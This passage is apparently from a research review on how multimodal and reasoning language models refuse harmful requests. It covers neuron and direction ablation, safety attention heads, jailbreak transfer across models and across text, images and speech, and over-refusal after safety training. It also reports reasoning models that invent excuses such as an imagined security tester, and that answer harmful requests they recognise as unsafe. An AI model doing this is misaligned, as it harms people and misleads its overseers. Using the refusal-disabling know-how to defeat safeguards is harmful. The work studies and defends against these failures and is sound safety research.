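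Li and colleagues' description of the text neurons as the dominant refusal pathway fits Qwen3-VL-2B much better than Qwen3.5-9B. In Qwen3-VL-2B, 48 neurons account for nearly all refusals of harmful questions, while in Qwen3.5-9B, ablating the text neurons barely affects those refusals. Averaged over the ten models, about half of the refusals of harmful questions and 70% of the refusals of harmful pictures remain after the ablation. Because many text refusals also survive, the surviving picture refusals are weak evidence for a separate visual mechanism.

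The team found these neurons without using any images, yet removing them lowered refusal of harmful pictures by 20 points on average. This is the ablation evidence for images that the steering studies lacked. In Qwen3.5-9B, refusal fell by 33 points for pictures but only 8 for harmful questions. Perhaps the model's refusals of harmful questions are so far from the decision boundary that removing 100 neurons seldom changes the outcome, while its refusals of pictures are closer to it.

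The strongest evidence for a partly separate mechanism comes from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-2B, which lost most of their refusals of harmful questions but kept more than half of their refusals of pictures. The scoring may explain part of this difference. The judge's prompt included the question and the response but not the picture, with an instruction to count a "generic non-answer" as a refusal. A model that missed the harm and listed vague, harmless steps could therefore count as refusing.

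Ablating the visual neurons had no consistent effect on the benchmark. Refusals of harmful questions changed by about one point on average, and refusals of harmful pictures rose by about five. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing the one visual neuron lowered refusal by 40 points on images from the sources used in the search, but didn't lower it on the benchmark. Li and colleagues suggest that such neurons track surface features of the images used in the search. Over 80% of the harmful images in that search came from one dataset. The comparison with text neurons is also uneven, since removing 105 neurons would normally have more effect than removing one.

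### Why the search might miss visual neurons

A model may be able to detect visual harm even if a search finds few neurons that do so. Suppose a prompt must move the residual stream 2 units along the refusal direction before the model refuses. For a harmful sentence, 20 neurons might contribute 0.1 each, and for a harmful photograph, 400 neurons might contribute 0.005 each. If the effects of control neurons vary by about 0.02, the search would find all 20 text neurons and none of the visual ones, although both groups supply the same 2 units to the refusal stage. But the search would also find no visual neurons if the 400 weak neurons formed a separate visual mechanism.

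Li and colleagues don't settle which of these is right. They write that "diffuse" means not concentrated in a few neurons, rather than absent, and that their interventions cannot separate dimensions specific to safety from the general complexity of visual processing. They also didn't examine the vision encoder, the projector, interactions between neurons or the movement of information between tokens. The last of these could matter a lot because they read neurons at the final token of the prompt, and so could miss a neuron that detects a weapon at the image tokens and passes the result on through attention.

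Finding no neurons also means different things for different models. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused only 5.7% of the images in the visual search, so there was almost no refusal to explain. Gemma 4 31B refused more than 90% by the keyword measure, and still no neuron passed. This is evidence that Gemma's refusal of pictures doesn't depend on a few strong neurons at the final token.

### Five dimensions against fifty

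The second argument for a difference between text and images concerns directions instead of neurons. Li and colleagues used generalised eigenvalue decomposition, a method that ranks directions by how well they separate harmful from harmless activations. They removed the top k directions at one layer and counted refusals by keyword. For text, the effect almost stopped growing after five directions, and for images it grew until 50. Hence their estimates of about five dimensions for text safety and at least 50 for visual safety. These are the falls in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in percentage points:

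| Directions removed | Text refusals | Text, random directions | Image refusals | Image, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 33 | 11 |
| 50 | 6 | 3 | 53 | 25 |
| 100 | 7 | 3 | 43 | 16 |

These numbers don't support the estimates well. Removing five text directions lowered refusal by only 5 points, so most text refusal doesn't depend on them at that layer. An effect that levels off near zero is weak evidence of how many dimensions the mechanism has. Arditi and colleagues eliminated nearly all refusals in text models by removing one direction, but they removed it at every layer. Of the five models that Li and colleagues report, only GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking showed a large drop in text refusal, 48 points, when five directions were removed.

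Subtracting the effect of random directions changes the image results considerably. One direction then accounts for 25 points and 50 directions for 28, so nearly the whole effect comes from the first. Li and colleagues start their comparison at five directions, where the adjusted effect is 22. The case for many visual dimensions is stronger in Qwen3-VL-2B, where the unadjusted effect grew from 7 points at five directions to 42 at 50. Without a random control, though, we can't easily tell how much of this growth is specific to safety.

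Another possible reason so few visual neurons passed the search is that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusals of images seem easier to disrupt by any means. Removing 50 random directions lowered its image refusals by 25 points but its text refusals by only 3. If changing a random neuron also disrupts image refusals more, the control neurons' effects vary more, and a candidate needs a larger effect to reach the same Z.

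### Groups of neurons shared between modalities

Other searches have found much more sharing between modalities. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the safety neurons for image risks and text risks in Qwen3-VL-8B overlap by 70% to 80% within each language. Li and colleagues found 92 text neurons and 3 visual ones in the same model.

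The two teams counted different things. Shi and colleagues scored each MLP neuron by its average activation multiplied by the length of the vector it writes to the residual stream. They took the top 3% in each layer on harmful prompts and discarded those that were also in the top 3% on harmless prompts. In a layer with 12,000 neurons, the top 3% is 360 neurons, and none of them has to affect refusal on its own. The choice of prompts can also inflate the overlap. Both sets of harmful prompts came from one safety benchmark and the harmless prompts came from a general test of visual ability, so a neuron that responds to any difference between the benchmarks can be selected both times. Refusal directions have the same problem when they are computed using the same average over harmless prompts.

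Masking the shared neurons is a better test. In *One Anchor for All*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) selected neurons that appeared for both image and text risks, and in both English and at least one other language. Masking them in Qwen3-VL-8B raised the attack success rate from 30.7% to 50.4% for image risks and from 19.6% to 51.0% for text risks. Masking random neurons changed each rate by less than 3 percentage points, and general ability hardly changed in either case.

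*SafeNexus* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) added speech and reported the most useful comparison. It selected safety neurons separately for text, images and audio, then identified those common to all three. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, masking all the neurons selected for images raised attack success on image prompts from 29.7% to 59.1%, and masking only the common neurons raised it to 52.1%. In a second model, VITA-1.5, the rate rose from 33.7% to 51.4% with all the image neurons masked and to 50.5% with only the common ones masked. Masking the common neurons therefore produced most of the effect of masking the full image set. It would help to know the effect of masking only the other image neurons, because the two groups' effects could overlap if one group backs up the other. The image and audio prompts also contained text, so some of the common neurons may respond to the text in all three cases.

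These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, because a neuron whose individual effect is too small to pass a test can still matter as part of a group. The masking results favour a shared stage that depends on many neurons, and the few strong text neurons are probably only part of it.

### Attention heads

Attention carries information from image tokens to the end of the prompt, so attention heads are a natural place to look for how images trigger refusal. In *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on the output of every head. When trained on 10% of a safety benchmark, the probes for more than half of the heads exceeded 80% accuracy. With only two training examples, the probes for a small group of heads still exceeded 80%, and the team called these safety heads. Zeroing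 32 of them lowered the refusal rate by 15% with almost no loss of general ability, whereas zeroing 32 random heads made the model produce irrelevant answers.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, fewer heads qualified when the prompt included an image than when it was only text, and the model refused less. After safety training on images, more heads qualified and the refusal rate rose from 41.9% to 81.3%. This would make sense if images send a weak signal to a shared refusal stage and training strengthens it. However, the harmful and harmless prompts differed only in their images, and a classifier on the vision encoder alone separated them with over 92% accuracy, so some of the heads may just carry the benchmark's visual style. Visual style can't be the whole explanation, because a detector built from the same heads was 88.6% accurate on a second dataset, where the vision encoder was no better than chance.

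Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, ranked attention heads by how far removing each one turned the main direction of the final layer's activations. They used 100 harmful prompts that the model had refused, and excluded heads that were also important on harmless prompts. The highest-ranked heads were mostly in early layers. Removing the top five raised attack success by 47% on average among prompts that the models had previously refused.

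In the team's plots of MiniGPT-v2-7B activations, harmful and harmless prompts separated only around layer 15. The team concluded that models assess safety before they fully understand the input. But an early head may be essential because it helps the model read the request, even if refusal begins much later. That would fit the middle-layer effects in the other studies. The 47% is hard to interpret without a comparison to random heads, since any disturbance can only raise attack success on prompts that the model has already refused.

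Neither study establishes whether the same heads are used for text and images. Zheng and colleagues compared how many heads qualified in each setting. The counts were similar in two models, but the heads could still be entirely different.

### Features learned from text that respond to images

The idea that text and images share internal representations of harm predates these searches. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. They used only text for training, but many of the resulting features also responded to images, such as a Golden Gate Bridge feature that was active on photographs of the bridge. Other features concerned deception, insecure code and dangerous content. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into the existence of these features,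 because a model can represent the concept of lying without lying itself.

Labels for such features can also mislead. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that the bridge feature's label describes only its strongest activations, and that the feature is usually active on text unrelated to the bridge. A photograph that weakly activates a "dangerous content" feature may therefore contain nothing dangerous. Researchers have since also trained sparse autoencoders on vision models, which makes image features easier to identify.

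Features of this kind, like the refusal direction, are directions that many neurons can contribute to. Different neurons can push the residual stream the same way, and the later layers respond to the total. This explains how text directions can transfer to images in MARS, and to speech in Foo and Lee's study, even though Li and colleagues found so few visual neurons. Qwen3-VL-2B would be a good model for testing this, because it still refuses 30% of harmful pictures without its text neurons. If ablating the text refusal direction at every layer stopped those refusals, the remaining visual neurons would have to be working through the same direction.

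## Whether attacks transfer between modalities and between models

Jailbreaks are another way to disturb refusal, and researchers can try them on commercial models whose activations they cannot read. If a prompt gets past refusal both in writing and when read aloud, refusal in text and speech may depend on the same mechanism. But work on "transfer" mixes two kinds of experiment. Some studies test one model in different modalities, for example by giving it a written jailbreak as speech. Others test whether an attack in one modality works on different models, for example by taking an image optimised to defeat one vision-language model and showing it to another. Only the first kind compares refusal in text with refusal in speech or images, but the best-known negative result about image attacks comes from the second.

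### Images that defeat only one model

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 open models. Every optimised image made the model it was optimised for answer harmful requests, and an image optimised for eight models at once worked on all eight. Almost no image worked on a model it had not been optimised for, even one with the same image encoder or language model.

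Attack images partly transferred between nearly identical models. When two models started from the same weights and one had some extra training data, an image made to attack one model raised the harmfulness score of the other's answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the model it was made to attack. More training weakened the effect. An image that worked against a model after one pass through its training data raised the same model's score after three passes to only about 40%, from about 30% with no attack.

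These failures are poor evidence that models have a separate refusal mechanism for images. The attack images didn't transfer even between models that were built on the same language model and so started with the same text refusal mechanism. They also succeeded about as quickly whether or not the underlying language model had safety training, so they may have controlled the output in general instead of disabling refusal.

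Schaeffer and colleagues failed to find image attacks that transfer, but they did not claim that such attacks were impossible. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) has since reported image attacks that do transfer.

### Why text attacks transfer more easily

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain the difference between text and images by where an attack acts. Suppose a model turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a vector of H numbers, and reads its output from that vector using a readout w:

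f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second model can compute exactly the same output from a differently arranged representation. Let its representation be Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix such as a rotation, and let its readout be Qᵀw. The two changes cancel:

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x)

Any change to x itself, such as a reworded prompt, therefore has the same effect on both models. A perturbation δ added to the representation does not. It changes the first model's output by w · δ and the second model's output by:

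(Qᵀw) · δ = wᵀQδ

These are equal for every δ only if wᵀQ = wᵀ, which Gupta and colleagues write as wᵀQ = w. This means the rearrangement Q must leave the readout w unchanged. For example, in two dimensions, let w and δ both be (1, 0), and let Q be a quarter turn. The perturbation changes the first model's output by 1. In the second model, Qδ is (0, 1), so the output doesn't change, even though the two models agree on every ordinary input.

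We can also ask how much harm would carry over by chance if Q were a random rotation or reflection. The perturbation of a given length that does most harm to the first model points along w. The transfer ratio, meaning the harm to the second model divided by the harm to the first, is then the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. It averages 0, because the perturbation is as likely to help the second model as to harm it. Its expected size, ignoring the sign, is about:

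√(2 / (πH))

For H = 4,096 this is 1.2%. The chance that at least a tenth of the effect carries over is below three in a billion.

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image behaves more like δ than like a change to x. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a revised version of the work, attributes this to how inputs enter the models. Text enters through a shared, discrete vocabulary, while each model's projector converts images in its own way. The argument is partly an analogy, since an image is also an input and real models aren't random rotations of one another. Altered images do transfer between image classifiers, so using images doesn't in itself prevent transfer.

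The experiments mostly support the explanation. Text attacks on vision-language models transferred to models outside the attacked pair with success rates from 0% to 100%. Transfer seemed stronger when the models had the same language backbone, and the image encoder made little difference. Perturbations inside one language model rarely worked in independently developed models, whose representations had an average cosine similarity below 0.05, but they worked between fine-tuned versions of a single Llama model, where the similarity was above 0.9.

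Gupta and colleagues also report that image attacks transfer when the models' representations are aligned. In their experiment, however, the perturbations that transferred were applied directly to the projector's output vectors, not to the input images. The result suggests that the language models respond similarly when the projectors are bypassed.

Text attacks need a looser similarity between models. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 text models using 10,329 jailbreak prompts. They counted two models as similar if both placed the same harmless prompts near one another, a measure that rotation doesn't affect. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other, and no very similar pair showed weak transfer. We would expect this from the derivation, because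 each model converts a written prompt into its own arrangement.

### Written jailbreaks read aloud

In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave each of five models the same jailbreaks as text and as synthetic speech. They also derived a limit on how far the results could differ between the two.

Let z be the model's internal state at a middle or late layer, and let u(z) be the probability of an unsafe answer from that state. The unsafe rate for speech is the average of u over the states that speech produces, and likewise for text. Because u lies between 0 and 1, the two averages cannot differ by more than the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of states. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits that distance in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how strongly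 a typical speech state reveals that it came from speech and not text. If the divergence is at most d, then:

|unsafe rate in speech − unsafe rate in text| ≤ √(d/2)

A divergence of 0.02 allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points. If 84% of written attacks got unsafe answers, the rate for spoken attacks would have to be between 74% and 94%. A divergence of 2 allows a gap of up to 100 points, so the rate for spoken attacks could be anything.

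Chen and colleagues estimated the divergence in two models for three published families of jailbreaks. They scored answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness, and the same limit applies to average scores:

| Model and jailbreak family | Estimated divergence | Largest gap allowed | Score in text | Score in speech | Spoken attacks answered without a refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, PAP | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 93% |
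| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, ReNeLLM | 3.33 | No limit | 0.62 | 0.36 | 93% |
| InteractiveOmni, PAP | 3.40 | No limit | 0.83 | 0.35 | 96% |
| InteractiveOmni, AutoDAN-Turbo | 3.13 | No limit | 0.94 | 0.33 | 95% |
| InteractiveOmni, ReNeLLM | 3.37 | No limit | 0.68 | 0.21 | 92% |

The inequality assumes that text and speech share a safety mechanism, so it can't prove that they do. Its derivation starts from a single space of internal states and a single function u that turns a state into an answer, whichever modality produced the state. If the two modalities also produce nearly identical states, a separate speech mechanism would have almost no difference to respond to. Only the size of d is empirical, and the estimates are fragile. Chen and colleagues reduced each state to 15 dimensions before measuring the divergence. This reduction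 can hide differences between speech and text but cannot create them, so the true divergence could be much larger than 0.02.

A large divergence doesn't imply different behaviour either. If every spoken input shifted the model's activations along a direction that no later layer used, the divergence would be very large even though the answers were identical. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the score fell by 0.25 for AutoDAN-Turbo and 0.26 for ReNeLLM, although their estimated divergences were 0.22 and 3.33.

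The last column matters more for refusal. InteractiveOmni used a refusal phrase in only 4% to 8% of its answers to spoken jailbreaks, compared with 62% of its answers to plain spoken requests. Searching for phrases misses refusals in other words, but the attacks apparently still got past refusal in speech. The model's harmfulness scores dropped sharply in speech apparently because its answers were less useful, rather than because the attacks failed to transfer. It may have understood the long spoken prompts less well. Chen and colleagues suggest that reading ReNeLLM's prompts aloud loses some of their content, which would weaken the attack whatever mechanism handles speech.

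### The same request, written and spoken

Ordinary harmful requests avoid some of these problems, because they are short and nobody has tuned them to one modality. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, gave two models 1,400 unsafe requests as text and in one synthetic voice. Phi-4-Multimodal tended to give more toxic answers to speech, and Qwen2-Audio gave more toxic answers to text. The differences were small, and toxicity measures offensive language, so polite instructions for a crime would score low. The team also measured how much safety worsened from text to speech, and Phi-4 scored 22% and Qwen2-Audio 31%. The safety labels used for that measure came from a language model and matched a human annotator's labels only 68% of the time.

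*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can keep one safety behaviour and lose another when requests move from text to speech. The eight model variants tested refused openly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. Gemini-3-Pro refused more often in speech, at 92.1% in clean speech compared with 82.5% in English text. But when users asked models to repeat or format credentials such as passwords and account numbers, Gemini-3-Pro leaked them in 23.9% of cases in text and 77.7% in clean speech. Gemini-3-Flash's leak rate rose from 68.5% to 89.8%. The open models leaked slightly less in speech than in text, but still more than 60% of the time.

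Gemini-3-Flash identified 98.0% of the sensitive English recordings when asked directly, but it leaked the contents of 88.8% of them, so failure to notice the sensitive content doesn't explain the leaks. The same gap between recognising a problem and acting on it occurs with text.

Wang and colleagues also tested harmless wording that becomes risky because of the voice, such as a child asking how to use a power drill. The safest of three text models responded appropriately 92.5% of the time when the written prompt stated that the speaker was a child. None of the eight model variants that had to recognise this from the voice exceeded 49.3%. Safety training on text seems to carry over much better when the risk is in the words than when it is in the voice.

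Adding audio can weaken safety even if the recording contains no speech. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) paired written requests with silence or background noise. Most of the open models gave unsafe or borderline answers more often than they did to the text alone, with an increase of up to 20 percentage points in Voxtral. The words were identical, so this resembles the effect of blank images on LLaVA-1.5 and could come from a similar offset. Answers were generally least safe when volunteers spoke the harmful content, but those prompts also included a written follow-up question, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speech.

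Attacks that include an image are not consistently more or less successful than text attacks. In *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), attacks on four frontier models succeeded 26.0% of the time as text and 24.4% with an image. In US English, only Pixtral Large showed a credible difference between text and image attacks, but in Mexican Spanish all four models did.

### What transfer implies about a single mechanism

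Text attacks transfer between language models that have no neurons in common, so separate mechanisms can share a weakness. The same could be true of text and speech within one model. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a shared mechanism is the better explanation, mainly because ablating the text refusal direction also weakened refusal of speech. Chen and colleagues used word-for-word readings, as Foo and Lee did, so their results may also depend on transcription.

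An attack may also fail to transfer for reasons other than separate safety mechanisms. It may have lost content in the transfer, the model may have misunderstood it, or a shared refusal stage may have received a weaker signal from one modality. Lost content and misunderstanding are less likely explanations for Gemini-3-Pro's leaks, because the words stayed the same and the model generally handled clean speech well. But a weaker signal would explain the leaks just as well as a separate mechanism would, and a commercial service may also run different filters on text and audio.

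Measuring activations during an attack would be more informative than counting how often it succeeds. If a written jailbreak and its spoken version both reduced activation along the text refusal direction, and restoring that activation brought back refusal in both cases, the attack would be suppressing a stage that text and speech share. If restoring it brought back refusal only for the written version, the spoken version would have to be bypassing refusal some other way.

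## Comparing models before and after reasoning training

Reasoning training changes a model's weights, so it can damage or replace the text refusal mechanism. Comparing a model before and after this training is easier than comparing unrelated models, because the trained version starts from the original's weights. A direction taken from the original therefore often still works in the trained version, without a map between their activation spaces.

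Some of these studies conclude that the trained model reuses the original model's safety representations, while another concludes that reasoning creates a distinct pathway to refusal. But the models were trained differently. Some learned to reason about mathematics or code from data with no safety content, and others learned to reason about whether a request is harmful.

### Models that recognise harm and answer anyway

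Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, trained mostly on mathematics, science or code. They gave each model the 313 harmful requests of the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no jailbreak. The original chat models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, while the reasoning models did so for 60% to 95%.

Yong and Bach had a judge model rate answers from 1 to 5 and counted anything above 1 as harmful, including a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail. They also limited the models' thinking to 500 tokens, so a model that would have decided to refuse later in its trace had no chance to. The strict scoring affects both versions of each model, but the thinking limit could inflate the difference between them.

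The reasoning traces often contain an excuse for answering. When asked for a strategy to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model assumed that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nothing in the prompt suggested this. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking and found it in 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, so it leaves many harmful answers unexplained. The models didn't simply copy these excuses, since common phrases such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical" never appeared in the training data of s1.1, one of the model series tested.

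When asked directly, the reasoning models classified 95% to 99% of the same requests as unsafe. This test had no harmless requests, so a model that labelled everything unsafe would have scored 100%. The reasoning traces are more convincing evidence that the models recognised harmful requests, because the judgements in them were unprompted. In over 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the trace included a statement that the request was harmful or illegal.

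### Steering with the original model's directions

To study the internal changes, Yong and Bach focused on s1.1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning examples. They used contrasting system prompts to extract two directions from the original Qwen model, one for compliance and one for perceived harmfulness. The cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal and harm recognition are separate.

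At the last token of a harmful prompt, before any reasoning, Qwen's activations pointed strongly away from compliance and s1.1's pointed towards it. The two models diverged in the later layers. This looks much like the effect of the compliant persona that Zhong and Li added to chat models, where the persona blocked a refusal signal the models had already computed.

The trace then shifts the activations further. On average, a self-jailbreaking sentence raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered the perceived harmfulness score by 2.9. As a control, Yong and Bach regenerated the sentence until it no longer made an excuse, and the scores changed by only −0.2 and 0.1, respectively. Steering s1.1 towards perceived harmfulness just after an excuse brought refusals back, as did steering it away from compliance.

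These results suggest that s1.1 reuses the original safety representations, but with a weaker link from harm recognition to refusal. Suppose that in the original model, a request's position on the refusal axis equals the strength of harm recognition, and the model refuses above 2. A request with a recognition strength of 3 is then refused. If reasoning training halves the link, the same recognition puts the request at only 1.5, and the model answers it even though it would still label it unsafe. Steering recognition up to 5 moves the request to 2.5, and the model refuses again. Steering wouldn't restore refusal if training had cut the link completely. An excuse in the reasoning trace makes refusal even less likely by lowering recognition itself.

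The measurements of perceived harmfulness are less reliable than those of compliance. Both models appeared to perceive the harmful prompts as safe when Yong and Bach computed the direction from response tokens, but as unsafe when they computed it from prompt tokens. Perceived harmfulness fell after an excuse in both cases. It's also unclear how much the excuses affect the final answer, since Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the first sentence of the trace largely determines whether a distilled model refuses. Steering also doesn't show whether the model's remaining refusals depend on the original direction. s1.1-7B still avoided a harmful answer to about a fifth of the requests, and Yong and Bach didn't ablate the direction to test this.

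### Penalising movement along a safety direction

If reasoning training weakens refusal by moving activations along an existing direction, preventing that movement should preserve refusal. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, tested this on Qwen2.5-3B and 7B. They first fine-tuned both chat models on 10,000 reasoning examples with long traces. The share of harmful answers on the HEx-PHI benchmark rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model.

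They then trained two probes at every layer. After the fine-tuning, the probe for harmful prompts was still about 98% accurate, but the probe for whether the model would refuse did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues call this a failure of decision rather than perception. But if the probes used activations from the prompt, as seems likely, the model may instead be deciding later, in the reasoning trace it now produces before answering.

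For the repair, the team took a safety direction ŝ from the original model by contrasting a fixed refusal with a compliant reply to each of 520 harmful prompts. During fine-tuning, they measured how far each chosen layer had moved along it:

d = (activation in the trained model − activation in the original model) · ŝ

loss = usual training loss + γ × (average of d² over the chosen layers)

Squaring d prevents opposite movements in different layers from cancelling in the average. If one layer moves by −2 and the next by +2, the average of d is 0 but the average of d² is 4. The 3B model did move in opposite directions at different layers.

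With the penalty, harmful answers fell to 10.0% in the 3B model and 11.3% in the 7B model, about the same as before the reasoning training. In the 3B model, penalising only layers 20 to 26 kept those layers in place, but later layers still moved, and the model remained unsafe until the team extended the penalty to layers 19 to 32.

This is good evidence for reuse in the 3B model, because holding activations in place along a direction from the original model also preserved its refusals. The 7B result is harder to interpret because the penalty also made the model write long traces less often, and most harmful answers after ordinary reasoning training came with long traces. The 7B model may have become safer by reasoning less. Both models also ended with slightly lower scores than the originals on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The 3B model fell from 29.7% to 25.9%, and the 7B from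 33.3% to 31.3%.

Zhu and colleagues also propose that reasoning training harms safety because the direction for correct reasoning points slightly away from the safety direction. The average cosine between the two was only about −0.13 in the layers they first targeted. Their correct solutions were reference answers and their incorrect ones were the model's own attempts, so the "reasoning" direction may partly reflect the difference between reference texts and the model's own writing.

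### Is reasoning to blame?

Similar fine-tuning reduced harmful answers in some models, from 12.7% to 5.0% in Gemma 3 4B and from 34.0% to 30.7% in Ministral 3 3B. In two attempts with Qwen2.5-14B, they fell from 7.0% to 6.3% and 4.7%. Model size can't fully explain why these models didn't become less safe, since Yong and Bach found large safety losses in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues trained small add-on matrices rather than all the weights, which may have limited the loss of safety.

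Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusal. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with short solutions. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes such losses to damage near the network's output, in a mechanism that routes harmful requests to refusal. This damage is close to the weakened link in s1.1, so it may not be specific to reasoning training.

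*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) suggests that the answers a model learns to give affect its safety more than their topic does. Training on harmless requests weakened safety when the model had initially tended to refuse them, the training answers differed greatly from its refusals, and no superficial cue could explain the difference. But chat models don't refuse mathematics problems, so this doesn't obviously explain what happened to s1.1.

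Zhu and colleagues' results give some reason to think the long traces make harmful answers more common. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 step-by-step mathematics solutions without marked-off traces, harmful answers rose to 12.7%, compared with 20.3% after training on the examples with traces. The two datasets also differed in subject and source, so the traces aren't the only possible cause.

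### The price of restoring refusal

Yong and Bach repaired s1.1-7B by adding only 50 examples to the 1,000 used to train it. The new examples came from STAR-1, a dataset of traces that apply written safety policies to harmful requests. Attack success on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss on tests of mathematics and science. In a Llama model trained the same way, attack success fell from 81.7% to 8.1%. Against WildJailbreak, a collection of varied jailbreaks, the repaired models still failed 19.7% and 24.6% of the time, respectively.

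Fifty examples could hardly teach a model to recognise every kind of harm, so the repair must rely on what the original model had already learned. But Yong and Bach retrained the original Qwen model on the combined data, rather than training a finished reasoning model on the safety examples. The examples may therefore have kept the link from weakening, which is probably easier than rebuilding it.

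Training a finished reasoning model to be safer can reduce its accuracy. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples with either a short, fixed trace followed by a refusal or a long trace. The accuracy figures are averages over three tests of mathematics and science.

| Version of the 32B model | Harmful answers | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
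| Original chat model | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| After further training on short refusals | 0.8% | 32.5% |
| After further training on refusals with long traces | 30.8% | 56.3% |

Short refusals made the model very safe but lowered its accuracy by more than reasoning training had raised it. Long traces reduced accuracy less but also restored less of the model's safety. Two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models showed broadly the same trade-off, although the long traces did not improve the safety of one of them, LIMO.

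Huang and colleagues call the loss of accuracy a safety tax. Five passes over 1,000 examples with a short, fixed trace may just teach a model to stop reasoning, so the loss doesn't necessarily mean that safety and reasoning compete for the same machinery. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that safety traces written by another model or a person make the trade-off worse because they don't match the model's own way of reasoning. The results for a DeepSeek model fit this argument. Training it on long traces from a related model lowered its GPQA score by only one point, though harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the model before safety training, which makes it a property of a particular training run. Yong and Bach's mixed training shows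 that the tax isn't inevitable.

These repairs may also cause over-refusal, but neither included a test for it. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that a distilled 7-billion-parameter model refused 1.6% of harmless requests before training on STAR-1 and 36.4% afterwards. Yong and Bach used only a twentieth of that dataset, so their model may have had a much smaller increase.

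### Training a model to reason about safety

A model can be safe after reasoning training. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), the three safest of 32 models were reasoning models. Two of them belong to the GPT-OSS family, whose developers trained the models to apply safety rules in their reasoning traces. A model that learns to refuse by reasoning might be able to refuse without the chat model's refusal mechanism.

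*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares three ways of teaching refusal to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. In plain fine-tuning, the model learned to copy good answers. In safety-reasoning fine-tuning, each answer came after a written explanation of why the request was safe or harmful. In preference optimisation, the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, using ORPO. For each model, the first two rows of the table give attack success rates in per cent, and the third gives the percentage of harmless XSTest requests refused.

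| Model and test | Before training | Plain fine-tuning | Safety reasoning | Preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, StrongREJECT | 65.5 | 34.3 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Llama, WildJailbreak | 55.5 | 47.8 | 45.3 | 21.8 |
| Llama, over-refusal | 6.0 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
| Gemma, StrongREJECT | 72.1 | 31.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma, WildJailbreak | 59.1 | 44.2 | 38.6 | 3.4 |
| Gemma, over-refusal | 0.4 | 36.0 | 0.8 | 31.6 |
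| Qwen, StrongREJECT | 33.3 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Qwen, WildJailbreak | 51.2 | 35.3 | 36.6 | 18.8 |
| Qwen, over-refusal | 17.2 | 62.4 | 24.0 | 32.0 |

Compared with plain fine-tuning, safety reasoning lowered both StrongREJECT attack success and over-refusal in every model. It made much less difference on WildJailbreak. Preference optimisation looks best against attacks, but it was trained on different data. The first two methods used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, whereas preference optimisation used 11,179 prompts built from a safety dataset, so some of its advantage may come from seeing more safety examples.

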